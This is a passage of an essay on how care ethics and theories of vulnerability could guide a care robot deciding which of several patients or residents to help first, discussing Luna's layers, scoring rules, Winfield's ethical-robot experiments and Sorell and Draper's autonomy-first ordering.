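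Fineman therefore objects to the phrase "vulnerable populations", because she thinks it associates vulnerability with "victimhood, deprivation, dependency, or pathology". The phrase also suggests that everyone outside those groups is safe, but a patient whom ward staff have marked as low risk can still have a stroke.

A hospital cannot use her theory to decide which of two patients to serve first, and she did not design it for that. She would more likely ask why the hospital has one robot and one nurse for thirty beds at night, because institutions cannot make people invulnerable but can provide resources that help them cope with harm and recover from it. That question is often more important than the order of service, since a hospital with enough staff will face fewer conflicts, but it doesn't help the robot choose between two patients who have already rung.

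### Sources and states of vulnerability

Mackenzie and colleagues try to keep both senses of the word by distinguishing the sources of vulnerability:

- Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. Everyone is exposed to hunger and isolation, and illness or extreme age increases the exposure.
- Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances. After a flood, a family with insurance and a working government may recover fairly soon, while a family in a poor country may remain exposed for years.
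- Pathogenic vulnerability is a subset of situational vulnerability. It comes from abuse or injustice, or from a response that was meant to help and made matters worse.

One of their examples of pathogenic vulnerability is that of people with cognitive disabilities, whose need for carers exposes them to sexual abuse by those carers. A care robot could also make residents more vulnerable if staff stop checking on them because the robot does it. If the robot then misreads a resident's condition, the staff who would have noticed are no longer looking. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger in chatbots that speak in a caring voice. A chatbot designed to reduce loneliness may displace the relationships that would have relieved that loneliness.

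These sources of vulnerability do not by themselves determine who should come first. A woman whose lungs are failing from old age is no less ill than one whose lungs are failing because her landlord ignored the damp. Knowing the source is more useful for deciding what to repair, since the landlord can treat the damp even though nobody can treat old age.

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds report in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (2012) that the bioethicist Dan Brock argues that people whose poor health compounds an injustice, such as poverty or homelessness, have a prior claim on resources over people with a genetic disease or an accidental injury. He adds that resources directed to the worse-off bring a greater relative improvement in health. Rogers and colleagues object that such judgements rest partly on the boundary between voluntary and involuntary behaviour, which is blurred.

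Brock's argument suits a health ministry deciding where to build clinics better than a robot deciding whom to help first on a night ward. Suppose two men have equally bad burns, one from faulty wiring in a slum and the other from lightning. Few people would want the robot to ask how each man got his burns before it fetched a dressing. If the robot had knocked over one of two equally injured residents in a care home, the home would owe him an apology and perhaps compensation, but it isn't obvious that the robot should treat him first.

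Mackenzie and colleagues' distinction between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability helps more with deciding who comes first. Dispositional vulnerability is potential, while occurrent vulnerability is actual and calls for immediate action. Every fertile woman is dispositionally vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable depends on things like her health and whether she can reach a hospital. *The Vulnerability Principle* makes a similar point with Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in shallow water. Another child walking on the shore could drown too, but nobody feels obliged to rush over and warn her.

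A simple rule follows, which is to deal with occurrent vulnerability before dispositional vulnerability. Under this rule, the robot would pass a frail resident who is asleep to reach a sturdy one who is choking, which is surely right. But the rule doesn't settle whom to help first when two residents are both in trouble now, and a home that followed it without exception would never get round to preventive work such as mending the handrail.

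### Luna's layers and three call bells

The bioethicist Florencia Luna argues that we should ask in what respects someone is vulnerable, rather than whether they are. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells her example of a woman in a country where the law limits women's reproductive rights. The woman is vulnerable because she lives under that law, not because she is a woman. If she is also poor and illiterate, she is more vulnerable than a rich, educated woman under the same law. Luna calls each of these conditions a layer. People may gain or lose layers one at a time, so changing the law would remove one layer but leave the woman just as poor.

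Luna later added the ideas of triggers and cascades, as *Vulnerability in practice* (2022) explains. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*, a study of ethical problems during the COVID-19 pandemic, defines a layer as a disposition that tracks an increased risk of harm or disadvantage in a specific context. A trigger is a condition that turns this risk into actual harm, and a layer with cascading effects can cause other layers or make them worse. Luna advises identifying the layers, finding out what could trigger them and dealing first with those with cascading effects.

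Suppose three residents of a care home ring at the same moment during the night. There is one robot, and the nurse is twenty minutes away. Ruth is 93, has a weak heart and has recently lost her husband. She has dropped her blanket. Daniel is 70 and strong, but he has diabetes. He took his insulin, then skipped supper, and he feels shaky. Helen is 81, has bad knees and needs the toilet, and when nobody comes she tends to go alone. Luna's approach might work as follows:

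1. List the layers. Ruth has her age, her heart, her grief and the cold. Daniel has the insulin and the missed meal. Helen has her knees and her habit of getting up without help.
2. Look for triggers. The missed meal has probably already lowered Daniel's blood sugar. For Helen, a long wait would be the trigger. For Ruth, nothing is likely to happen in the next few minutes except that she gets colder.
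3. Follow the cascades. Daniel may become confused and then lose consciousness, after which he can no longer ring. Helen may fall and break a hip, and might never walk alone again.
4. Act on the layer. The robot alerts the nurse and takes juice to Daniel. On the way it tells Helen through the intercom when it will arrive, which may keep her in bed. It goes to her next and brings Ruth's blanket last.

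If the staff had ranked the residents by label or by number of layers, the robot would have gone to Ruth, who would head almost any list of vulnerable residents and has the most layers. So a layered approach only works if staff ask what each layer would lead to. Over a whole year, Ruth may well be the most vulnerable person in the home. That is a good reason to give her a warmer room, more visits and perhaps the companion robot in the afternoons, but not to bring her blanket before Daniel's juice.

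Thinking about layers would also improve the harm figure in the earlier calculation. The harm from neglecting Daniel includes whatever happens when he collapses alone, which is far worse than shaking hands. Staff who scored only what he reported would rank him too low.

The advice to put cascades first has a limit. A choking man has one urgent layer of vulnerability, and he will die without help. A resident who has lost her hearing aid may miss the call to supper, then her tablets, then a warning about a wet floor. A robot that always put cascades first would look for the hearing aid before helping the man. Luna developed her approach for research ethics and public health, where people usually have time to plan. It is more sensible to judge a cascade's importance by the harm it may end in, and the choking man is already close to death.

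Luna and Mackenzie's group disagree about method. In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, Luna (2018) denies that taxonomies are useful for analysing vulnerabilities. One reason, according to *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study on the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, is that ethics committees that rely solely on a taxonomy may tick boxes and neglect how different sources of vulnerability interact. In Daniel's case, neither the insulin nor the missed meal would have been alarming alone. But the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since staff could use the taxonomy to search for layers and then examine how they affect one another.

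Some field research supports describing vulnerability in layers. For *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, researchers in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam first asked key informants whom to recruit as vulnerable. The informants named groups such as people with other illnesses, health workers and wage workers. The researchers then analysed community stories, found a more complicated picture, and concluded that overlapping layers might describe vulnerability better than groups. This finding is about how to describe vulnerability, so it only indirectly supports using layers to decide who gets help first.

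### Labels and unwanted protection

Much of the case against labelling groups as vulnerable comes from medical research. In 1979 the Belmont Report, by an American commission on research ethics, singled out groups such as racial minorities, the very sick and people in institutions for special attention. Rogers and colleagues describe how critics have since attacked such labelling as too narrow, because it reduces vulnerability to an inability to give informed consent, although a dangerous protocol can also harm people who are fully able to consent. Critics also consider it too broad, because the list of vulnerable groups has grown to include nearly everyone.

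Labelling people as vulnerable has also led to their exclusion from research. When researchers leave out children, pregnant women or people with mental illnesses to protect them, doctors have less evidence about how to treat these groups. *Shared decision making in mental health* calls this a paradox, since a label meant to protect people leaves them unprotected.

A care home could repeat the mistake on a small scale. If the robot's map shows a red mark beside Ruth's door, new staff may assume she is a fragile old woman before they meet her, and start asking her visitors instead of Ruth what she would like for lunch. Luna recommends recording circumstances instead of a general label. If staff note that Daniel has not eaten since taking his insulin, the note will be out of date by breakfast, but the word "vulnerable" may stay in his file for years.

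Xu and colleagues make a similar proposal for chatbots. They imagine a user who is 78, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the system has a separate rule for each group, it must either apply the strictest rule, so that a person with several vulnerabilities faces the most restriction, or apply the first rule that matches, which is arbitrary. They propose that the system instead respond to the situation it can observe, set priority by urgency, and drop its assessment when the situation ends.

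Even so, stigma can come from what residents see as well as what the software records, since they will notice if the robot goes to the same door first every night. People who need a high vulnerability score to get any help, as some people seeking housing do, face greater pressure because they have a reason to present themselves as helpless.

Putting the most vulnerable person first also risks paternalism. Mackenzie and colleagues think Goodin's account leaves room for this because he concentrates on protecting people from harm and gives too little attention to their autonomy. In their view, those who respond to vulnerability should aim to enable or restore a person's autonomy wherever possible. Helen may prefer to walk to the toilet alone and take the risk. If being near the top of the list means that a robot appears whenever she stands up, she loses some of her privacy.

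The home can avoid some of this by separating a resident's place in the queue from permission to intervene. A robot that reaches Helen first can offer her an arm and leave if she declines it. This helps less when a resident cannot refuse, and staff then have to rely on what they know of her earlier wishes.

Dodds suggests a way to shorten the queue. She argues that a wheelchair user may be vulnerable without being dependent if his home, workplace and public transport let him manage without another person's help. Similarly, if Helen had a bathroom beside her bed, she might not need to wait for the robot at all, and she would probably prefer that to being helped first.

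### If everyone is vulnerable

Critics of Fineman can argue that if everyone is vulnerable, calling someone vulnerable cannot show who to help first. Rogers and colleagues agree that calling everyone vulnerable can make people less responsive to particular needs. But a condition that everyone shares can vary in degree, just as everyone has a body temperature and nurses can tell which patient has the higher fever.

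The measure needs more than one part, however. Schroeder and Gefenas argue that a definition of vulnerability should combine external danger with a person's inability to protect herself. *The Vulnerability Principle* illustrates the second factor with a runaway trolley that can go down either of two tracks. Five people on one track could easily step aside, while one person lies unconscious on the other. The essay suggests that few people would send the trolley towards the unconscious person, although they would usually want to spare the larger number. Proposals to put pedestrians ahead of drivers also rest on the idea that people who cannot protect themselves need more protection. On a ward, this idea favours the unconscious patient over a man who can still shout for help.

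When one resident is in greater danger and also less able to protect himself, he comes first. But suppose Ruth is in slight danger and can do nothing about it, while Helen is in serious danger but could avoid it by staying in bed. Their order depends on how much weight each factor gets, and the concept of vulnerability doesn't determine the weights, so it can rank many pairs of people but not all of them. This is a limitation for a programmer, but it doesn't make the concept useless, since doctors also compare patients on several measures that have no common unit.

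### The resident who never rings

Ruth, Daniel and Helen all rang, but a resident with dementia may have forgotten what the call button is for, and a robot that responds only to evidence of need may have no evidence about her. This is a serious drawback of giving up labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge it for children who use chatbots. In their view, the main risk to these children is that the system shapes what they expect of relationships before they can question it, often without any sign in the conversation. Knowing that the user is a child may then be the only warning available. Xu and colleagues therefore keep group membership as one piece of prior information among several, which can raise the general level of protection but does not determine the response.

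The same compromise would work in a care home. Staff can record which residents do not use the call button and have the robot check their rooms regularly. They would use what they know about groups to decide where the robot looks, and what it finds to decide whom it helps first. Residents who are asleep and comfortable would lose very little, and nobody would get priority merely because of a diagnosis.

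Looking takes time, though. If there are five such rooms and each visit takes three minutes, a round every half hour uses half of the robot's time. Residents who ring will wait longer, and some will complain that the robot is visiting people who want nothing. They have a point if the robot hardly ever finds anyone who needs help. The home should then schedule fewer visits but not stop them altogether, because the robot would then help only residents who can ask.

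No list will include everyone who keeps quiet. A healthy widower of 66 who has not eaten properly for three days may not belong to any group that anyone thought to record. The home could have the robot visit a few rooms at random, or ask the staff who bring the meals to notice which plates come back full. Before call buttons, somebody had to walk down the corridor and look in at every door. If the home introduced the buttons to get residents help faster and then cut back those rounds, it has made the residents who never ring more vulnerable.

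## Can such an ordering be written into a robot?

A care home can schedule rounds for residents who never ring, but no schedule covers every moment when two people need help at once, so somebody has to give the robot a procedure for choosing whom to help first. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several, some drawn from care ethics and some from older theories. Most describe how a robot should treat one person, so a hospital has to extend them to rank two people's claims.

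### Tronto's elements as design requirements

Much of the discussion starts from the work of Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist who studies care robots. She combines care ethics with value-sensitive design, a method in which engineers settle which human values a technology should serve before they build it, and then check the design against those values. Her care-centred version takes its values from Tronto's four elements. In outline, a design team would proceed like this:

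1. Describe the setting, such as a surgical ward at night or a private flat.
2. Describe the task and everyone who takes part in it, including staff and relatives.
3. Work out how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness show in that task when people do it well.
4. Give the robot functions that preserve those elements, and leave to people whatever the robot would spoil.

Lifting a patient out of bed is a good test. A nurse who sees the patient wince will shift her grip, so attentiveness and responsiveness are part of the lift. A robot that lifts smoothly but cannot detect the wince is only competent. Its designers might add pressure sensors or keep a nurse at the controls.

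For the unconscious patient and the man making demands, the method would turn the robot's existing duties under Tronto's elements into requirements, such as a sensor that detects a silent patient. Tronto later added a phase, "caring with", in which citizens share the work of care and can trust one another to do it. Such trust matters to a patient in a queue, who will wait more calmly if he believes his turn will come. But neither the four steps nor the elements determine which bed the robot should go to first.

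Pirni and colleagues want to give the program something more definite to apply. They are wary of long lists of rules, because every added rule can conflict with the others and nobody can foresee every case. With a single rule, such as maximising wellbeing, engineers would still have to say whether wellbeing means happiness, satisfied preferences or years of life. So they settle on two principles, autonomy and vulnerability. They cite Collins as a precedent for putting principles into care ethics, but these two are their own. They call the principles "orientative", an idea they take from Kant, meaning that the principles guide conduct without dictating each act. Neither has priority, even in extreme conflicts.

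Their account of autonomy makes this more useful for ranking than it sounds. On their view, a person acts autonomously when he acts on a principle that everyone else affected could also adopt, not whenever he does what he wants. The man on the ward is entitled to be heard, but he could hardly accept "help whoever demands it first" if he were the one lying unconscious. Autonomy therefore gives his demand little support and vulnerability favours the unconscious patient, so nobody has to decide which principle is stronger.

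In other cases, the two principles conflict. Helen, the care-home resident with bad knees, wants to walk to the toilet alone. Her vulnerability is a reason to send the robot to her at once, but her autonomy is a reason to keep it away. If a neighbour is also waiting for help with his dinner, the robot's choice depends on how strong Helen's claim is, and two principles of equal rank do not settle that. Pirni and colleagues leave turning the principles into design requirements to later work.

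They do suggest that, since a robot cannot feel sympathy, engineers could program it to repeat behaviour that people approve of and change behaviour that they dislike. They call this "synthetic sensitivity". It seems a good way for a robot to learn how fast to lift someone or how loudly to speak, but it would be a dangerous way to learn whom to help first, because an unconscious patient can neither thank the robot nor complain. After a month of praise from patients whose small requests it met quickly, the robot would have learned to go to people who can praise it. Designers could avoid this by letting approval affect the robot's manner but not its ranking of needs.

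### Settled cases and scored acts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, derived their ordering from cases. They programmed a small humanoid robot to remind patients to take their medicine, and had to decide what it should do when a patient refuses. Letting her skip the dose may harm her, but insisting overrides her wishes. The Andersons gave a learning program examples in which bioethicists had resolved conflicts between autonomy, harm and benefit. The program searched these for a pattern, which the robot then applied to new cases. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe this as using machine learning to "discover" ethical principles.

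Suppose the ethicists agree that one patient may refuse a tablet for a mild headache, but that the robot should tell a doctor if another refuses a drug that keeps her heart in rhythm. The program might infer from these cases that a refusal stands unless the likely harm exceeds a certain level. When a third patient refuses an antibiotic, the robot compares the likely harm with that level. Nobody has to state the order of duties in advance, which suits care ethicists who trust judgement about cases more than principles.

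The Andersons' robot orders duties owed to one patient. To rank the claims of two, it would need examples with two patients, and ethicists agree mainly about the easy ones. Everyone would send the robot to a choking man before a man who wants a pillow. If the agreed examples all involve urgency gaps of at least four points on a ten-point scale, the program may learn to rank by urgency alone and then apply that rule to a gap of half a point, where the ethicists had not agreed. The hospital could present the program's extrapolation as expert consensus. Someone ought to check how close each new case is to the agreed examples and have the robot ask for help when a case is far from all of them.

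The Agent-Deed-Consequence model, from Dubljević's group, scores the agent's character or intentions, the act and the outcome, and combines the scores into one judgement. The group has also connected the model with deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, so that a judgement can become an instruction.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Call the silent, urgent patient A and the demanding one B. The agent's score is the same whichever patient the robot helps, unless designers score the patients' characters, which would rank people instead of claims. The choice therefore depends on the scores for the act and the outcome. Helping A scores -0.2 for the act, since A has not consented, and 0.8 for the outcome, for a total of 0.6. Helping B scores 0.3 for the act, since he asked, and 0.2 for the outcome, for a total of 0.5. If the designers count any total above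 0.4 as obligatory, the robot is obliged to help both.

In standard deontic logic, *O*(A) and *O*(B) together imply *O*(A and B), so the robot is obliged to help both patients at the same time. But it can only be at one bed, and the logic does not allow an obligation to do the impossible, so the program contradicts itself. The designers could go back to the totals and send the robot to A, but the difference of 0.1 depends entirely on how much they subtracted for the missing consent. The operators are more useful for ruling actions out. For example, staff can understand and check a rule that the robot may never leave a patient hanging in a lifting sling, whoever else calls.

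### One pair of patients, three rules

Any scoring system also needs a rule for combining factors, and that rule can matter more than the scores. Suppose, again only for illustration, that A has an urgency of 8 out of 10 and makes no demand, while B has an urgency of 5 and makes a demand of strength 10.

Under a weighted sum, each patient's score is *urgency + w × demand*, where *w* is the weight the designers give to demands. A scores 8 and B scores 5 + 10*w*, so B goes first when *w* exceeds 0.3. Under strict priority for urgency, the robot uses demand only to break ties in urgency, so A always goes first. Under a third rule, the robot uses the weighted sum but calls a person when the scores are within 2 points of each other.

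| Weight on demand | A's score | B's score | Weighted sum | Strict priority | Call a person within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | A | A | A |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7 | A | A | Person decides |
| 0.3 | 8 | 8 | Tie | A | Person decides |
| 0.4 | 8 | 9 | B | A | Person decides |
| 0.6 | 8 | 11 | B | A | B |

A care theorist could accept the weighted sum's use of more than one feature of each patient. But she would object to letting a strong enough demand put a patient ahead of someone in greater danger. She would also object to adding points for volume, since responsiveness means using what B says to correct his urgency score. The 5 might become 9 if he says he has chest pain, or 1 if he says his tea is cold.

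Strict priority protects the silent patient, and it fits Noddings's remark that a carer turns first to whoever is in immediate pain or peril. It works less well when urgencies are close, because a patient at 5.1 would always come before a patient at 5.0, even if a nurse had just given the second patient terrible news and he was begging someone to stay. The rule also assumes that the robot can measure urgency accurately. If each estimate may be wrong by 2 points, A's true urgency could be 6 and B's could be 7. On a busy ward, a patient whose needs are always mild might never be helped, which Bubeck's principle of equal care is meant to prevent.

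The table shows a defect in the rule that calls a person when the scores are close, because B can delay help for A by shouting. A care theorist might otherwise prefer this rule, since it leaves the choice to someone who can talk to both patients. On urgency alone, A leads by 3 points and the robot doesn't need to consult anyone. When demand has a weight of 0.2, B's demand narrows the gap to 1 and the robot stops to call a nurse. Any demand of 5 or more would do the same. The repair is to measure closeness by urgency and to have the robot start towards A while it calls. The designers must also decide what the robot does when nobody answers, because it will need that fallback at four in the morning, when the nurse is twenty minutes away.

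The first two rules differ less than they seem to. If staff record urgency in whole numbers and the weight on demand is below 0.1, the weighted sum works exactly like strict priority, because even the strongest demand adds less than one point. An outsider who knows only that a hospital uses "a weighted sum of several factors" therefore knows very little about who goes first.

### Two small robots and a hole

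An early experiment gave a robot two claims that it could rarely meet together and no rule for choosing between them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, used e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of an ice-hockey puck. One ran what the team called a consequence engine, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings. The engine repeatedly copied the current situation into the simulation, tried out each possible next action, scored the results, and passed its evaluation to the robot's controller.

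The basic problem had a single stand-in for a human, another e-puck that could not detect a hole in the floor and drove straight at it. The hole was virtual. The team scored outcomes from 0, completely safe, to 10, very dangerous, as Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, set out:

| Robot's action | Outcome for the robot | Outcome for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
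| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all its possible actions would leave the human equally safe, the robot was to choose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it was to choose the action that left the human least unsafe. Here that meant moving ahead and to the right and risking a low-speed collision, because this lowered the human's danger score from 10 to 4. In every physical trial, the robot moved into the path of the e-puck representing the human and triggered its collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole.

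Read as a ranking, the rule gives strict priority to the human. According to Dennis and colleagues, the code instead scored each action with a weighted sum of four things: how close the action brought the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a human, and how close it brought the robot to the humans. The team chose the weights so that the sum imitated the strict priority. To find out how the robot's safety ranked against a person's, a reader would have had to look at those weights.

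The team then added a second stand-in, also heading for the hole, and arranged the start so that the robot would detect both at about the same time. Winfield's blog post on the work, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), reports 33 runs. The robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. Dennis and colleagues' paper gives matching percentages, with at least one rescue in about 58 per cent of runs (19 of 33) and two in 9 per cent (3 of 33).

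In the 14 failures, the robot had time to save one of the stand-ins. The videos showed it setting off towards one, detecting the other almost at once, and turning towards that one instead. Winfield calls this dithering. It happened because the engine evaluated the situation afresh on every cycle, and the robot kept no lasting record that it had already started a rescue. Because the two dangers were nearly equal, a small change in position could reverse the choice, and each reversal used up time.

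Winfield explains that the team considered a rule for choosing whom to save but decided against it, partly because ethicists should settle such a rule and partly because they wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma. That was reasonable for an experiment. When the robot saved just one, it was usually the one that happened to be slightly closer, which shows what can happen on a ward if engineers wait for ethicists to rank needs and the ethicists decline.

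Winfield and colleagues say that remembering the first decision and sticking to it would be "just as bad", since the robot would go from indecision to "uni-decision". That seems too harsh for this arena. The robot saved 22 of 66 stand-ins across the 33 runs, but if there was always time to reach one, a robot that tossed a coin and kept to the result would have saved at least 33. The warning makes more sense where circumstances change. A robot fetching a blanket should not carry on when someone down the corridor stops breathing. It needs a rule that makes it work much as nurses do, finishing what it has started unless a new claim is clearly more serious.

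The numbers are weak evidence about hospitals because they come from one set of small machines on a robot-football pitch, in a situation the team had balanced on purpose. A hospital robot would rarely meet two emergencies in the same second. But near-ties between ordinary requests will be common, and the fault did not depend on how serious the harm was.

### What later robots changed

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, rebuilt the idea on larger humanoid robots. The first engine had tried every available action on a map divided into squares (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018). About once a second, the new robot instead sampled up to five places it might walk to: the two goals in the arena and three points along the human's predicted path. A separate "ethical layer" scored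 these options and could force the controller to take one.

The scoring combined two of the rules compared above, putting the human's safety first up to a threshold and weighing lesser matters together beyond it. If the layer predicted that an option would leave the human's safety at 0.75 or lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, that prediction alone determined the option's score. Above 0.75, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether it was obeying an order. The robot walked to a dangerous spot when the human ordered it to, but if the human was about to walk into danger, it disregarded the order and carried it out afterwards.

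A care theorist could accept much of this. In the earlier illustration, a hospital might rule that any patient with an urgency of 7 or more comes before every patient below 7, whatever anyone demands. A would go first. Between two patients at 4 and 5, staff could take comfort, waiting time or a half-finished conversation into account. But a single point on an uncertain scale would decide who goes first between a patient at 6 and one at 7, and the hospital would still need a rule for two patients at 7 or above.

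Vanderelst and Winfield also dealt with needless switching. The layer enforced its best option only if that option led the next best by at least 0.2, so that noise in the scores would not turn the robot back and forth. But all four of their experiments had a single stand-in for a human, so they never tested the change on the problem that had caused the dithering. Taken literally, the margin might not solve it. If two people are in equal danger, neither rescue leads by 0.2, so the layer enforces neither and the robot goes on with what it was doing. That is fine if it was already on its way to one of them, but if it was doing something else, it helps neither. When two rescues are nearly tied, the robot has reason not to switch between them, but it should still start one without delay.

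Dennis and colleagues replaced the weights with an explicit list of parties in order of priority. Their engine filters the robot's options one party at a time. It first keeps only the actions with the lowest total harm to humans, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest harm to robots. Because the order is written down, a program can check it mathematically against every combination of outcomes. The team proved, for example, that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only when every other action would do so too.

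Adding up harm within a group has an odd result. On the original scale, a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, so two collisions (8) are better than one fall, but three (12) are worse. An engine using those scores would let one person fall into the hole if the only way to prevent it was to bump gently into three others. Collins's account of needs has a similar difficulty with the scale.

The list ranked humans above robots and did not distinguish one human from another. In a simulated version of the experiment, on a five-by-five grid, human 1 never fell into the hole, while human 2 fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole tended to lie between it and human 2. Dennis and colleagues call this an artefact of the set-up and note that a random choice among equally good squares would have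 changed the result. Still, it shows that a robot can follow explicit priorities correctly and leave one of two people with equal standing bearing all the risk because of how it chooses where to move.

A hospital could make the same mistake by putting a robot's charging dock at one end of the corridor, even if the rule about urgency is sound. So staff have to check which patients wait, bed by bed, as well as whether the program follows the list.

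Dennis and colleagues acknowledge other limits on what their language can express. It treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, covers only the next action, and needs its priorities supplied from outside. The lack of context would trouble a care ethicist most. Dennis and colleagues also expect it to cause difficulties in homes, where a resident's privacy competes with the need to report a problem.

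*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, continues this work by adding a planner to the ethical layer, so that the layer can propose a rescue itself without waiting for the controller to suggest one. It also adds a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that logs how the layer reached each choice. A family could use the log to find out why the robot passed their father's door. Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can show that such a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, only that it acts for the right reasons. They used Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a simple ethical code for testing, and they acknowledge that those laws contain no way to decide between two humans in danger when only one can be saved. Someone still has to supply a ranking, though the planner, the recorder and the proofs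 make it easier to carry out and inspect.

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* gives a practical reason why these engineers have worked with outcomes, even though their robots are meant for homes and hospitals. A simulation can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot on duties or virtues. Care ethics looks harder still, because a simulation that predicts where a person will walk has no information about what that person means to others.

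### Techno-care and its critics

Some of these difficulties may come from using the wrong theory. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, argues that care ethics is ill-suited to the design of care robots. One reason is that van Wynsberghe herself describes care ethics as a perspective from which one begins to theorise, not a "pre-packaged ethical theory". Tamir adds that its founders wrote for human carers, who are trained but not designed. They therefore had no reason to ask how transparent a carer's inner workings should be, or who is at fault when a carer's software fails.

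The deeper complaint is that a robot lacks the motives and feelings that caring involves. As Tamir presents the theory, carers act partly from memories of having been cared for, and they respond with real feeling to the person in front of them. A robot's "motivation" is a technical prompt. It can be watchful and quick to respond in a technical sense, but Tamir doubts that a patient's response to it can mean the same as a response to a nurse. Whether a machine without feelings can judge between people is a further question.

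Tamir proposes an "ethics of techno-care" addressed to the people who program and deploy the robots. It starts from a three-way relationship between the patient, the robot and the human carer who uses it. Its elements include privacy, accountability, attention to cultural differences, design that is sensitive to human care, and no more deception than the patient's wellbeing requires. For instance, a robot that helps someone dress might turn its head away, even though it has no eyes in the ordinary sense. Designers should adjust such behaviour more finely the more vulnerable the person is.

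Gary Chan Kok Yew takes the opposite view, that care ethics is the most suitable framework for guiding the design of care robots. Tamir reports and rejects this view, but there is a good reply in its defense. A design framework guides human designers, who can notice needs, take responsibility and listen to complaints. When a team adds a sensor for patients who cannot call for help, the team is being attentive, so the sensor does not need to feel anything. Van Wynsberghe's method already works this way, and her remark about a pre-packaged theory explains why designers need a method for applying the theory to a machine.

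The two sides are also closer than the argument suggests. Tamir says the new framework will draw mainly on care ethics, with changes, and then on bioethics, AI ethics and robot ethics. Yew could accept most of that framework as what care ethics requires when a carer uses a robot. Tamir is right that accountability for software needs rules that Gilligan and Noddings had no reason to write, but a defender of care ethics can adopt those rules without giving anything up.

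Changing frameworks makes only a limited difference for the two patients. Tamir considers a relationship with one patient, and the lift that van Wynsberghe's method analyses so well also involves only one. Neither framework specifies how long B may shout before the robot should leave A, or what the robot should do if the nurse does not answer. A hospital that adopted either would still have to choose a threshold, a margin and a place to park the robot, and it could ask patients and night staff about all three before putting the robot into use.

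## Whose claim comes first when one machine serves several people?

Patients and night staff would probably disagree about how a hospital should set up its robot. A patient may want to sleep through the night, while the nurse wants him turned every two hours and his daughter wants a message each time. The managers who paid for the robot may care most about avoiding complaints. These people have different roles and disagree about what the robot should do for one patient, whereas two patients who ring at once may disagree about which of them it should help first. Rules for settling conflicts over one patient's care usually specify whose wishes count, which is a separate question from whose need is greatest.

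### Autonomy before safety

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, propose an order for a robot that lives with one person. They wrote it for ACCOMPANY, a project funded by the European Union that adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, as a companion for frail older people. The intended users live alone and can still make their own decisions. The robot fetches things, gives reminders and can call for help after a fall. Sorell and Draper want its design to promote six values:

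- autonomy, which is setting one's own goals and choosing the means to them;
- independence, which is carrying out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources;
- enablement, which is having the means to carry them out;
- safety, which is being able to avoid pain and harm readily;
- privacy, which is pursuing one's goals unobserved;
- social connectedness, which is regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

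Sorell and Draper argue that when these values conflict, autonomy should normally prevail, even over safety, because that is how we treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but he can normally still see friends she disapproves of. Old age may make him slower and more forgetful, but many younger people are slow or forgetful too, and we let them make their own decisions. An older person whose mind is not impaired should therefore have the same freedom, including the freedom to make mistakes.

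In their view, safety cannot be the supreme value, because many risks lead only to minor or tolerable harm. Someone may accept a week of bruises to avoid a week in a chair. Falls become more serious with age, so if a small risk of injury were enough to justify interference, a 90-year-old woman could make few decisions for herself.

There are exceptions. A robot should not obey a user who asks it to drop him over a balcony, since it could not normally tell whether he was competent to make the request. It should stop what it is doing if he falls or his vital signs suddenly change, and may sometimes have to report a fall against his wishes. This resembles the rule Vanderelst and Winfield gave their humanoid robot, which obeyed orders until it predicted that a person would be in enough danger. Both rules set a threshold for overriding the user, and Sorell and Draper want that threshold to be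 high.

Suppose an 84-year-old widow is clear-headed but unsteady on her feet, and refuses to use her walking frame. Her son, who lives an hour away, wants the robot to remind her about the frame whenever she stands up and to message him whenever she falls. On Sorell and Draper's account, she may switch off the reminders, and the robot should not normally report on her to outsiders without her permission. Her son cannot change the settings when he visits either, because the robot gives its user's orders more authority than a visitor's. If she is lying unconscious, it should call for help. The case is harder if she is on the floor, awake, and tells the robot not to call anyone. They think a fall need not be an emergency if the user feels able to cope, but they do not specify how long the robot should rely on her judgment.

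The son may reply that he is the one who will have to drive over at midnight. Kittay would recognise his claim as a carer. Sorell and Draper consider a proposal that an older person's autonomy should count for less the more her carers give up for her, but they are not persuaded that autonomous older people overburden their carers. They add that the question does not arise for their robot, because its users have only moderate disabilities, and that the burden of proof will generally be on carers.

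That answer mostly sets the problem aside, because moderate disabilities tend to get worse. A better answer is that the son has a claim over his own time, so he may tell his mother that he won't come out for every fall, but this doesn't entitle him to have her monitored. If she has nobody else to rely on, though, his refusal may leave her little choice but to accept the monitoring.

### The ACCOMPANY focus groups

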